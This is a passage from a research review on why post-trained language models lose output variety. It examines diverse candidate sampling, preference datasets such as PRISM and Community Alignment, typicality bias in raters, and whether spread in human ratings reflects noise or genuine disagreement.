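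Next, 21 models answered the same prompts in their own words, 20 times each. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now more than a year old. GPT-4o judged each answer by comparing it with the balanced answer participants had seen. In English, nearly all the models had average scores on the secular-rational and self-expression side.

These English answers matched 41% of human preference scores. The researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% leaned further towards traditional or survival values than any of the models did. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese as in English, though less strongly. In Hindi, some of them gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

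For preference data, it matters more how often a set of candidate answers contains the missing values. Averaged across models, sets of four independently sampled answers included at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. If the rate were the same for every prompt, about 4% of single answers would be traditional and 9% survival-oriented. Choosing words more randomly did not reliably add the missing values, because a model can phrase the same values in many ways.

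### Asking one model for different answers

Zhang, Milli and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in a candidate set makes similar answers less likely. They prompt one model to write the whole set at once: "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Like verbalized sampling, this works because the model writes each answer with the earlier ones in its context. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the prompt named neither.

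Replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" show the difference. When GPT-4o answered four times independently, every reply began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four replies together, one recommended spending five minutes on the task and another said that life isn't all about productivity. A rater can express a view about work by choosing between those two.

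#### Training on PRISM's prompts

The researchers used PRISM to test whether the candidate set affects what a model can learn. They consider this dataset, collected in 2023, the most diverse open one before their own. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues describe 1,500 participants born in 75 countries, most of whom talked with some of 21 models and rated the replies. Many of the conversations concerned values or controversial subjects. Up to four models answered a participant's first message. The participant then continued with the highest-rated model and rated two of its replies at a time. Those two replies were more alike than the first replies had been, and their ratings were closer together.

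Zhang, Milli and colleagues kept PRISM's opening prompts but replaced its human ratings with the choices of a GPT-4o judge, which always favoured one of the four values. They compared three sources of candidates: independent answers from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and four answers that Llama wrote together. With each source, they tried to steer two Llama models towards the judge's preferred value by four methods:

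- putting ten preferred answers in the prompt as examples
- supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers
- DPO
- group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to a prompt against one another

The same judge then compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means the judge found no overall shift towards the value. The table shows the DPO results for the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

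| Value the judge favoured | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, answers written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Answers written together beat both alternatives in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. Even secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models already favoured, became easier to learn. A rater who wants secular answers also can't express that preference when all four candidates are equally secular.

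Zhang, Milli and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that standard methods fail to learn these preferences from independent answers, since fine-tuning on the answers from 21 models reached win rates of 60% to 65% for survival values. The gains from varied candidates were also uneven, with supervised fine-tuning towards secular-rational values reaching only 55% to 57%. For GRPO, part of the advantage may come from the weaker KL penalty that the researchers often used with the varied candidates, because models trained on the independent answers tended to collapse into refusals. The DPO runs in the table all used the same penalty.

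The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results. Its mistakes matter less here because the experiment tested whether a model could learn the judge's preferences, whatever they were. But a judge that always favours one value is much more consistent than a group of people. The experiment shows that varied candidates make a preference learnable, but it doesn't show that a model trained on many people's conflicting choices would keep them all.

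#### PRISM's participants two years later

Models did learn something from PRISM's human ratings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on everyone's pooled ratings and another that also learned a separate adjustment for each person. Two years after the original study, 530 participants returned and compared both versions with the original model and with models that received a description of the user in the prompt.

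Participants did not know which model was which. They preferred the individually adjusted model's first reply in 31.8% of trials, the pooled model's in 28.5% and the original model's in 22.0%. Adjusting to each person therefore added little beyond pooled training.

This would make sense if PRISM's candidates had varied too little to reveal individual tastes. It could also be, as Kirk, Liu and colleagues suggest, that people share most of their preferences, or that the pooled model already fitted participants who returned to the same topics. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. They did find that both trained models wrote longer replies than the original, flattered more, and were more inclined to act as a friend. Candidates that express the same values can still differ in length and tone, so a model can learn about those from raters' choices.

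### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang, Milli and colleagues then used their sampling method to collect a new dataset, Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries, and about two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The researchers told raters to follow their own opinions rather than guess what the company or other people might value, which is the opposite of what InstructGPT's raters were told.

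Each conversation began with three answers that Llama 3.3 70B had written together and one default answer. In later turns, all four candidates came from negatively correlated sampling. Raters explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ about the same answers, whereas PRISM had only one rater per prompt.

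The raters are less representative than the survey's participants. All of them needed some English to follow the instructions, people over 55 often had trouble with the software, and only 8% of the American raters had no education beyond secondary school. The researchers selected subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance them by education.

Showing raters varied answers also doesn't ensure that training serves every group of raters equally well. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) used standard DPO to train a small Llama model on PRISM and on the English part of Community Alignment. They measured how much more probable the trained model made a rater's chosen answer than the rejected one. With both datasets, this margin tended to be smaller for education groups that contributed fewer comparisons.

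### How strong the evidence is

Zhang, Milli and colleagues chose the two value dimensions in advance, although an exploratory study of about 1,000 people, who could also write their own answers, had suggested that these dimensions mattered. They point out that if ordinary candidate sets miss even such broad differences in values, they probably miss subtler ones too. But success on these dimensions doesn't show that negatively correlated sampling would help with other preferences. For example, a request for "diverse values" might do little to widen the range of jokes or story plots.

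The 41% figure is less certain than the coverage figures because the scoring treated people and models differently. A person who chose the balanced answer scored 0.5, but a model's answer that was only slightly more secular than the balanced one could score 1, because the judge had to pick a side unless it was exactly undecided. The judge was also wrong in 9% to 20% of cases when the researchers tested it on the hand-picked answers.

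People's scores also rested on far fewer answers than the models' scores did. Of the 20 prompts a participant saw, about 14 concerned the two dimensions, and Americans chose the default for 61% of prompts. That leaves about five or six scored choices, or roughly three per dimension, while each model's score was an average over about 21 answers per dimension if the prompts were evenly split. If someone picked at random among the three curated answers, the standard deviation of their score would be 0.24 over three choices and 0.09 over 21. So some of the spread among people would appear even if their tastes were identical.

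#### How often people chose the default

The excluded choices also show what people do when a model's usual answer appears beside real alternatives. If all four answers had been equally attractive, participants would have chosen the usual answer 25% of the time.

| Country | Default answer chosen |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

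People in every country favoured the default, so a lack of alternatives can't be the only reason raters choose conventional answers. But averaged over the five countries, people preferred one of the other answers about half the time, so a candidate set of only default-like answers would often have left out their first choice.

Some participants may have chosen the default over an alternative they agreed with because the alternative was awkwardly written. Llama wrote the default simply to answer the question, but wrote the alternatives to represent a perspective, which can make a reply sound forced. In one of the paper's examples of negatively correlated sampling, a reply to the procrastinating user begins "As someone who values productivity". The researchers later told the model to avoid such openings when they collected Community Alignment.

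Zhang, Milli and colleagues left out the default choices because the default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave people with those values two suitable answers and everyone else one. When they included these choices, scores shifted towards self-expression, but many people in every country still leaned towards survival values. Scores on the traditional dimension remained balanced.

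## Do raters' tastes explain the lost variety?

When Zhang, Milli and colleagues offered people real alternatives, many still chose the default answer. They may have found it better, or just more familiar. A taste for the familiar can explain why models lose variety only if raters favour typical text even when it is no better. The variety must also disappear at a stage of training that uses raters' choices or is indirectly influenced by them.

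### A test on equally correct answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who proposed that typicality bias causes mode collapse, looked for the bias in the HelpSteer dataset. According to *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 people in the United States rated model answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Zhang, Yu and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and counted the answer with the higher helpfulness rating as the winner.

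To measure typicality, they calculated the average log-probability per token that a base model gives each answer. If d is the difference between the averages for answers A and B, the regression assumes that

P(A is rated more helpful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αd))

The estimate of α, which represents the strength of the bias in the theory, was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. The researchers also fitted α to 28,283 pairs with any combination of correctness ratings, using the difference in correctness as a second predictor.

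| Pairs | Base model | α | Gain in win probability, from one standard deviation below the mean to one above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal correctness | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.57 | 17 points |
| Equal correctness | GLM 4.5 | 0.65 | 19 points |
| All, adjusted for correctness | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 | 28 points |
| All, adjusted for correctness | GLM 4.5 | 0.49 | 29 points |

If one answer in a pair is one standard deviation more typical than the other, the other is one standard deviation less typical, so the 17 points are the gap between their chances of winning. The more typical answer wins about 59% of the time, about nine points better than a coin toss, and the less typical one wins 41%.

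The gains are larger across all pairs than across pairs matched on correctness, even though α is smaller, because typicality differs more within those pairs. The odds ratios that Zhang, Yu and colleagues report imply that d has a standard deviation of about 1.3 across all pairs and 0.6 across the matched ones. So answers that differ in correctness also tend to differ more in typicality, which suggests that the two are related.

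#### What matching on correctness leaves free

Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes a successor dataset, reports that helpfulness ratings in the original dataset had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness, 0.63 with coherence, 0.26 with verbosity and 0.24 with complexity. An answer that contradicts itself or wanders off the subject is probably less predictable and less helpful. The regression would count a preference against such an answer as typicality bias.

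Matching on correctness is also imprecise because the ratings have only five levels. Two answers that both score 3 may not be equally correct, and the more correct one may also be more typical.

Length is another possible confounder. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found that short texts can look atypical just because they are short. The opening words of a text are hard to predict, and a short text has few later words to bring its average surprise down. When they scored a one-word story, "Silence", without its prompt, it had about three times the average surprise of a normal story. Scoring texts with the prompt in front reduces the problem, but longer answers may still get slightly lower average surprise. HelpSteer's raters also found longer answers somewhat more helpful, and the regression did not adjust for length.

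HelpSteer also records coherence and verbosity, so matching on those ratings as well would give a stricter test. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness is 0.94. Based on the squared correlations, correctness accounts for about 73% of the variation in helpfulness in HelpSteer and 89% in HelpSteer2. A separate taste for typical text could therefore explain less of the variation in HelpSteer2.

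HelpSteer's prompts were also about 2,500 characters long on average, far longer than a request for a joke about coffee. The theory predicts that typicality matters most for jokes and stories, where many answers are equally good. Correctness is a poor measure of their quality, so a good test on them would need to match answers in some other way.

### Agreement across four datasets

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also ran a simpler check on 2,500 pairs from each of four datasets. They counted how often a base model gave a higher probability to the answer that the dataset marks as preferred. The table shows the range across five base models.

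| Dataset | Source of the judgements | Agreement with the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 52–56% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56–61% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 58–60% |
| Skywork Preference | Mixed | 59–62% |

With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about two points, so the lowest result (51.6%) is consistent with chance. Agreement was weakest on the summaries, which human raters judged. UltraFeedback provides no evidence about human taste, because GPT-4 made its judgements.

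The check also did not match answers on quality. Base models are trained on a lot of competent writing, so they may assign higher probability to the answers raters prefer simply because those answers are accurate and well formed. Agreement would then exceed 50% even if raters had no preference for typical answers.

### Why answer length changes the effect

Even if the whole of α is bias, its effect on a trained model depends on how long the answers are. Because the regression measures typicality per token, the exponent γ, which determines how strongly training favours common answers, falls towards 1 as the number of tokens, n, grows:

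γ = 1 + α/(βn)

The next table applies this formula to the HelpSteer estimate of 0.57. It includes a much weaker KL penalty because *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes β = 0.001 as commonly used.

| Answer length | γ when β = 0.1 | γ when β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 1.29 | 29.5 |
| 200 tokens | 1.03 | 3.9 |

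HelpSteer's answers averaged about 500 characters, or roughly 120 tokens, which gives a γ of 1.05 at β = 0.1. This seems too close to 1 to explain much narrowing.

Defenders of the theory can reply that long answers also differ more in total log-probability. Suppose one 200-token answer is more typical than another by 0.62 per token, the standard deviation in the matched HelpSteer pairs. The total difference is 124. Multiplying it by γ − 1, or 0.0285, gives about 3.5, so training raises the odds of the more typical answer more than thirtyfold. For 20-token answers with the same difference per token, the total is 12.4 and γ − 1 is 0.285, so the product is the same. Length therefore cancels out, and training can have a large effect even when γ is close to 1.

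But this reply works only for answers whose wording differs in typicality throughout. Suppose two 100-token answers are identical except that one recommends a cat and the other a budgie, and the reference model is four times as likely to recommend the cat. Their total log-probabilities differ by only log 4, or about 1.4. At β = 0.1, training raises the ratio from 4 to about 4.3. If the answers were single words and the same α applied, the ratio would exceed 10,000.

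A preference for typical wording as strong as the one estimated from HelpSteer could therefore make the wording of long answers more predictable while hardly changing which pet they recommend. The same preference could narrow the range of ideas much more if answers are very short, the KL penalty is weak, or unusual ideas also need unusual wording.

### Predictable text is often better text

Experiments on text quality give another reason to expect a positive α even without any bias. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues asked 146 crowdworkers to rate how GPT-2, a 2019 model, continued a given passage. The continuations ranged from very improbable to very probable under the model.

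Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell. In one set of examples, a continuation at −229 was gibberish, one at −86 was reasonable and one at −23 repeated the passage it was meant to continue. Fewer than 0.5% of the model's ordinary samples had log-probabilities above the turning point, so over nearly the whole range that the model normally produced, more probable text was rated higher on average.

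The decline among the most probable texts contradicts the assumption that more typical text always earns more reward. It resembles the inverted U that Gold and colleagues found for melodies, though the most probable texts here had an obvious defect. Current models rarely write gibberish, so the link between probability and quality may now be weaker than it was for GPT-2.

#### An attempt to separate taste from quality

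A clean test would give raters two equally good stories that differ only in predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to build such pairs with Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and tried three methods:

- They asked the model for a story to which it would give a probability below 10%. The resulting stories were no less predictable than ordinary ones.
- They raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its words more randomly. This made the story less predictable in 19 of 20 pairs.
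- They paired ordinary stories that already differed in predictability. The differences were real but much smaller.

The two researchers then read eight pairs from the second and third methods without knowing which story was which. They judged the more predictable story better in six pairs. But three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones. In one of those three, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, has not existed for centuries. Preferring the more predictable story in such a pair is good judgement rather than a bias towards predictability.

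The readers didn't always dislike unpredictability. They judged one of the less predictable stories, which scored 4.5, both better and more creative than its partner. With so few pairs, some of them chosen for being extreme, this comparison can't establish whether readers generally prefer predictable or unpredictable stories. But it does show why a correlation between typicality and ratings is weak evidence of bias. Raters tend to prefer typical text, but no experiment here shows that they prefer it when quality is equal.

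### When variety disappears during training

If raters' choices were the main cause of narrowing, variety should fall mostly during preference training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested this on Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers release a copy from each stage of training. They had 13 versions, each with about 7 billion parameters, answer each prompt from 15 tasks 16 times. They measured variety as the average distance between the answers' embeddings.

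Olmo 3 has three lines of models trained from the same base model. The Think models reason at length before answering, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models are trained with reinforcement learning directly on the base model. The table shows how much each training stage changed variety, in percentage points of the base model's level.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
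|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In both model lines that used SFT, it accounted for the largest loss of variety relative to the base model. The Think models learned from about 2.3 million example answers written by only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that these examples were too alike.

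The Instruct figure does not show that variety rose during the model's SFT stage, from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. That stage started from the Think model, which had already gone through SFT, and trained it on answers from a wider range of sources. SFT had reduced variety in the Think model, so its effect depended on the data and the starting point.

DPO removed more variety from the Instruct line, which had more left to lose. But human raters did not choose the answers in either line's preference data. Some pairs came from Delta Learning, a method that pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's, and GPT models judged others. Human taste therefore can't be the direct cause of these losses. Raters may have influenced them indirectly if the models that wrote the examples or judged the pairs had learned from human preferences.

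#### Lost errors and lost ideas

Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the fall in variety among all answers with the fall among correct answers only. For HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the fall remained when they counted only correct programs. For mathematics, 57% to 64% remained, and for IFEval, a test of following instructions about format, 83% remained. The view that conventional answers are better therefore explains much of the loss in code but far less elsewhere.

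For stories, the effective number of different answers fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models, but an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero models kept the base model's variety, but the judge preferred them to the base model only about half the time.

On the story prompts, the answers' meanings converged, but a measure of how many different phrases they contain rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the finished Think model. A taste for typical wording, applied token by token, should have nearly the opposite effect. The comparison isn't decisive, because base models often repeat phrases within a text, and training may have raised the score by removing that repetition.

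#### Other models

The loss also appears in Tülu 3, another open model family. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that a diversity score for the 70-billion-parameter version fell from 22.5% for the base model to 5.3% after DPO, with part of the drop already present after SFT. When they used verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several answers with their probabilities, the score after DPO was about 15%. Training had therefore made much of the variety less likely to appear without erasing it. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that changing how people use a trained model can't solve the problem, but their main test was to switch off the model's reasoning.

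Preference training itself seems to make models' answers less varied. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) compared five pairs of open models, one in each pair with preference training and one without, on tasks such as choosing the colour that a word brings to mind. The preference-trained models generally showed less of the variation found between people, and no model reached the human level.

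In four of the five pairs, however, the preferences came from AI feedback. Only Llama-2-Chat was trained on human preferences, and it was compared with a base model that had had neither SFT nor preference training. That comparison can't separate the effect of the raters' preferences from the effect of the example answers used in SFT.

### Whether AI judges acquire a taste for the predictable

AI judges now supply much of the preference data, so their tastes matter too. The main experiment by Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether training makes a model prefer predictable writing. They followed two families of models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through each stage of training. Every version wrote short stories from ten prompts, then judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. They used the other family's base model as an outside measure of how predictable a story was.

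| Stage of the writer | OLMo-2, change in surprise | Zephyr, change in surprise |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | −9.2% | −24.9% |
| After DPO | −7.0% | −24.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | −7.7% | – |

By this measure, all of the increase in predictability came at SFT. DPO appeared to play a larger role by a second measure, which compared how well each family's final model and its base model predicted the same story. Relative to the base model, the final model predicted stories from after DPO better than stories from after SFT, so DPO may teach each family its own habits that an outside model doesn't detect.

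The models' judgements changed far less. When asked which of two stories was better, no trained model's estimated preference for the more predictable story rose by even one percentage point. Given the uncertainty in these estimates, the increase could be as large as about five points for the pairs that differed most. OLMo-2's base model already slightly preferred predictable stories before this training.

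These results come from small models and only ten prompts. The two stories in each pair also came from different training stages, so it was hard to tell whether a judge preferred predictable writing or the writing of a particular stage. Still, the models' writing became much more predictable without a comparable change in their taste as judges.

Training did create other problems. Zephyr's judges increasingly favoured longer stories. When asked which story was "more creative", the SFT version of Zephyr preferred a story with its words scrambled to the original 87% of the time. Preference data from such a judge could distort a model's writing even if the judge had no preference for typical text.

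### Narrowing without raters

Reinforcement learning can narrow the range of a model's answers even when no rater is involved. A weak KL penalty amplifies small differences in reward, and those differences can come from errors in the reward model as well as from the preferences of a modest majority of raters.

GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with β = 0.001, if two answers were equally likely before training, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring one about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other afterward. If two jokes are equally good but the reward model scores one slightly too low, the trained model would almost always tell the other.

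Random errors should favour a common joke on some prompts and a rare one on others, whereas typicality bias should consistently favour the joke that was already most common. To identify the cause of lost variety, researchers therefore need to check which answers the model still gives, not just whether it gives fewer different ones.

Even that check can be misleading, because one answer may dominate when all rewards are equal. The trained model then keeps the answers in the same relative proportions as the reference model. If one answer is much more likely than the others in the reference model, it remains so after training, and weakening the KL penalty doesn't change that.

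GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce a random number, either 1 or 2. Both numbers earned the same reward, and no rater had expressed a preference for either. In all but one of the ordinary training runs, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

The exact solution of the RLHF objective does not require such a complete collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026) argues that maximising average reward itself makes models settle on a few outcomes, even when others are about as good.

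GX-Chen and colleagues prevented the collapse in many runs by giving good but rarer answers a higher reward. In the notation of the typicality theory, their correction sets α to −β, which makes γ zero, so all sufficiently good answers become equally likely. Rewarding rarity can thus offset a loss of variety even when a taste for typicality did not cause it.

### Models that vary more than people

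Some trained models give answers that vary more than people's, which a general theory of narrowing doesn't predict. Skobelev and colleagues compared four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families with human survey answers and human solutions to programming problems. They used the collision ratio, which is above 1 when a model's answers are more alike than people's. Three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on the surveys. On the programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model's programs varied more than people's.

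The direction depends on how the model's errors line up with the human distribution. Write p for the human probabilities, q for the model's and b = q − p for the error on each answer. Then

Σq² − Σp² = Σb² + 2Σpb

The first term on the right is never negative, so on its own it makes the model too repetitive. The second is negative when the model gives too little probability to common human answers, and if it is large enough to outweigh the first, the model varies too much. Skobelev and colleagues also include a term for how much q varies between training runs, which adds repetition on average.

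In the pets example, people recommend a cat 40% of the time, fish 30%, a hamster 20% and a budgie 10%. A model that recommends each 25% of the time has errors of −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. The first term is 0.05 and the second is −0.10, so the model's collision probability is 0.25, compared with 0.30 for people, and the collision ratio is 0.83. This model offers more variety than people do, but it recommends budgies two and a half times as often as they do.

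When Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned the models on human answers, the median ratios moved towards 1, whether they had started above or below it. They also proved that the human and model collision probabilities can't differ by more than the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model. A model that imitates the full range of human answers closely enough must therefore reproduce their variety. SFT doesn't inherently reduce a model's variety, which is consistent with the recovery in the Instruct line of Olmo 3.

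### How much taste can account for

The Olmo 3 results give a rough estimate of how much of the loss came from preference training. DPO removed 4 points in the Think line, about 6% of its net loss of 62, and 23 points in the Instruct line, about 35% of its net loss of 66. Taste can directly account for at most these shares, because DPO can also narrow a model by amplifying majorities or small accidental differences. Any taste in these models' preference data came from AI judges or from how developers constructed the pairs.

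The shares could be larger in models that learn from human choices. They also depend on the order of the stages. DPO removed little variety from the Think line partly because little remained after SFT. Raters' tastes could also contribute to the loss at SFT if developers choose example answers, or the models that write them, because people like their style. None of these experiments measured that indirect influence.

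Raters' taste for typical text probably contributes to mode collapse, especially when answers are short and similar in quality and the KL penalty is weak. But it can't explain most of the lost variety in the models whose training stages researchers have measured separately. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the one made by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who say that typicality bias plays a "central role" in mode collapse.

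A more direct test would be to train two models on the same pairs of answers, one using the raters' actual choices and the other using choices rebalanced so that, when two answers were equally good, the more typical one won only half the time. The difference in variety between the two models would show how much was lost because of raters' taste.

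## Is the spread in human answers error or real disagreement?

Karouzos and colleagues found that much of the variety that training removed from Olmo 3's programs consisted of wrong answers. The spread in human answers may contain errors too, and a model that drops those has improved. But if people differ because they want different things, a model that drops the differences serves fewer of them. The spread has at least four sources:

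- Mistakes: a rater who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia prefers the answer that says so.
- Careless answers: one participant in the PRISM dataset scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, report.
- Taste: of two people who read a short and a long version of the same correct explanation, one prefers the short version and the other the long one.
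- Moral or political disagreement: one person would give the only available kidney to a patient with young children, and another to the patient who has waited longest.

All four sources look the same in preference data because each shows up as a rater preferring one answer to another. Telling them apart takes further evidence, and the table shows what evidence each source should produce.

| Source | Same choice when asked again? | Follows values or background? | Predicts new choices? | Survives better information? |
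|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Usually | Follows knowledge | On the same subject | No |
| Carelessness | No | No | No | Nothing to correct |
| Taste | Usually | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Moral or political view | Usually, less so in hard cases | Often | Yes | Often |

When people give the same answer each time they are asked, carelessness is a less likely explanation. But they may still be mistaken, because people repeat a false belief as reliably as a firm preference. The only way to tell the two apart is to give people better information and see whether their answers change.

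### Many raters for each answer

Most preference datasets have too few judgements of each answer to show how opinion divides. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes Infinity-Chat, a dataset of 26,070 open-ended questions from real chatbot users. Most of these questions are not densely rated, but 50 of them have 25 ratings of each of 15 answers and 25 comparisons of each of ten pairs of answers, for a total of 31,250 judgements (18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons).

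Raters often split over which answer was better. For some pairs, their judgements were spread almost evenly from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. The models' answers were much more uniform. Jiang and colleagues had 25 models answer each of 100 prompts 50 times, and in 79% of cases the average similarity between a model's answers to a prompt was above 0.8. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared time to a river, and a smaller group of answers compared it to a weaver.

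Jiang and colleagues then compared average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four AI judges. The correlations were lower for answers of similar quality and for answers that divided the raters. They conclude that reward models often give different scores to answers that people like equally well. If so, training would favour one of those answers for no good reason.

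#### Why the correlations would fall anyway

Selecting answers with similar ratings lowers a correlation even if the reward model is no worse at judging them. Let r be the correlation across all answers, and let u be the standard deviation of the human ratings after filtering, divided by the standard deviation before. If the reward model's scores rise linearly with human ratings and scatter around that line by the same amount throughout, the new correlation is

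r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Filtering shrinks the variance that human ratings explain from r² to r²u², while the unexplained variance stays at 1 − r². The new correlation is the square root of the explained share of the remaining variance.

Jiang and colleagues' strictest filter for similar quality kept only the middle half of the ratings and any others within half an interquartile range (the width of that middle half) of it. If ratings were normally distributed, this would keep 82% of them and give u = 0.69. A correlation of 0.50 would then fall to 0.37 with no change in the reward model.

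The filter for disagreement has a similar effect. When raters split evenly over a pair, their average preference is close to zero, so the most disputed pairs have a narrow range of averages. The disagreement measure for pairs is also ambiguous, because it gives the same score to an even split and to a pair that every rater calls a tie. The researchers found the same pattern when they chose the subsets in other ways, but any set of answers of similar quality has a narrow range.

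A fairer comparison would divide the raters into two halves and measure how well one half's average predicts the other's on the same answers. If that correlation fell as much as the reward model's, we could not conclude anything about the reward model from the drop. The evidence that raters often split doesn't depend on these correlations, but it doesn't show whether the same raters would split the same way if they rated the answers again.

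### Asking the same person again

Repeated judgements show how much of a split is lasting. Suppose each rater has their own probability π of choosing answer A over answer B. Let m be the average of these probabilities and V their variance. The chance that two different raters agree is

1 − 2m(1 − m)

One rater makes the same choice twice with probability π² + (1 − π)², or 1 − 2π + 2π². The average of π² is m² + V, so the average chance that raters agree with themselves is

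1 − 2m(1 − m) + 2V

People agree with themselves more often than with each other by 2V, where V is the variance in lasting preferences across people. With a 60/40 split, two raters agree 52% of the time. The split is entirely noise if individuals also repeat their own choice only 52% of the time, and entirely lasting disagreement if they always repeat it. A repeat rate of 76% is halfway between. The calculation assumes that raters don't remember their first choice and aren't influenced by habits such as always picking the answer on the left.

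In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how consistently people decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, based on eight facts such as number of dependants, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Six of the cases appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same case changed about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case.

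People were most consistent when seven facts favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and they changed their answers more often when the facts were more evenly balanced. Someone who finds two patients almost equally deserving may answer differently on another day without being careless. Such near-ties are useful information in preference data because they suggest that either answer would do.

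Some participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been tired, or may have worked out what mattered most to them. A developer should ignore changes caused by fatigue but follow a considered change of mind, and can't tell from the choices alone which occurred.

Slight preferences seem especially unreliable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs of answers again after three days. Their "slightly better" judgements were so inconsistent that the paper tested models only on the "much better" ones. This makes the data cleaner but removes the close comparisons in which taste may matter most.

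Even within one session, people's judgements depend on how researchers ask for them. Kirk and colleagues had PRISM's returning participants both rate and rank four models after talking with each. The two methods gave the same favourite 68.8% of the time, far above the 25% expected by chance, but nearly a third of favourites changed with the method.

### The argument that many ratings are not preferences

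Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should establish whether ratings express preferences before debating how to combine them. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people answered the same political questions almost at random when asked again months later. Respondents may invent an opinion to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

The researchers distinguish four kinds of response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no opinion. A constructed preference is one a person forms on the spot, based on whatever seems important at the time. A measurement artefact results from a confusing task or a rater who didn't read the answer. The last is a genuine preference, which may still be weak.

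PRISM reports 44 cases in which the same person gave the same answer to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
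| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the cases can't be used to estimate what proportion of all ratings are non-attitudes. The researchers also classified the cases by their own judgement. PRISM's participants often rated several replies at once, so the score for a greeting may have depended on the replies beside it.

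The broader estimate of inconsistency in PRISM is less well supported. Of 683 pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, 136 had scores at least 15 points apart. But only 65 of those 136 pairs involved the same prompt and the same answer, and rating two different answers differently is not inconsistent.

Their evidence on wording is stronger. In PluriHarms, a dataset of human ratings of how harmful prompts are, they compared scores for three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. The scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

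#### The prompts whose verdict changed

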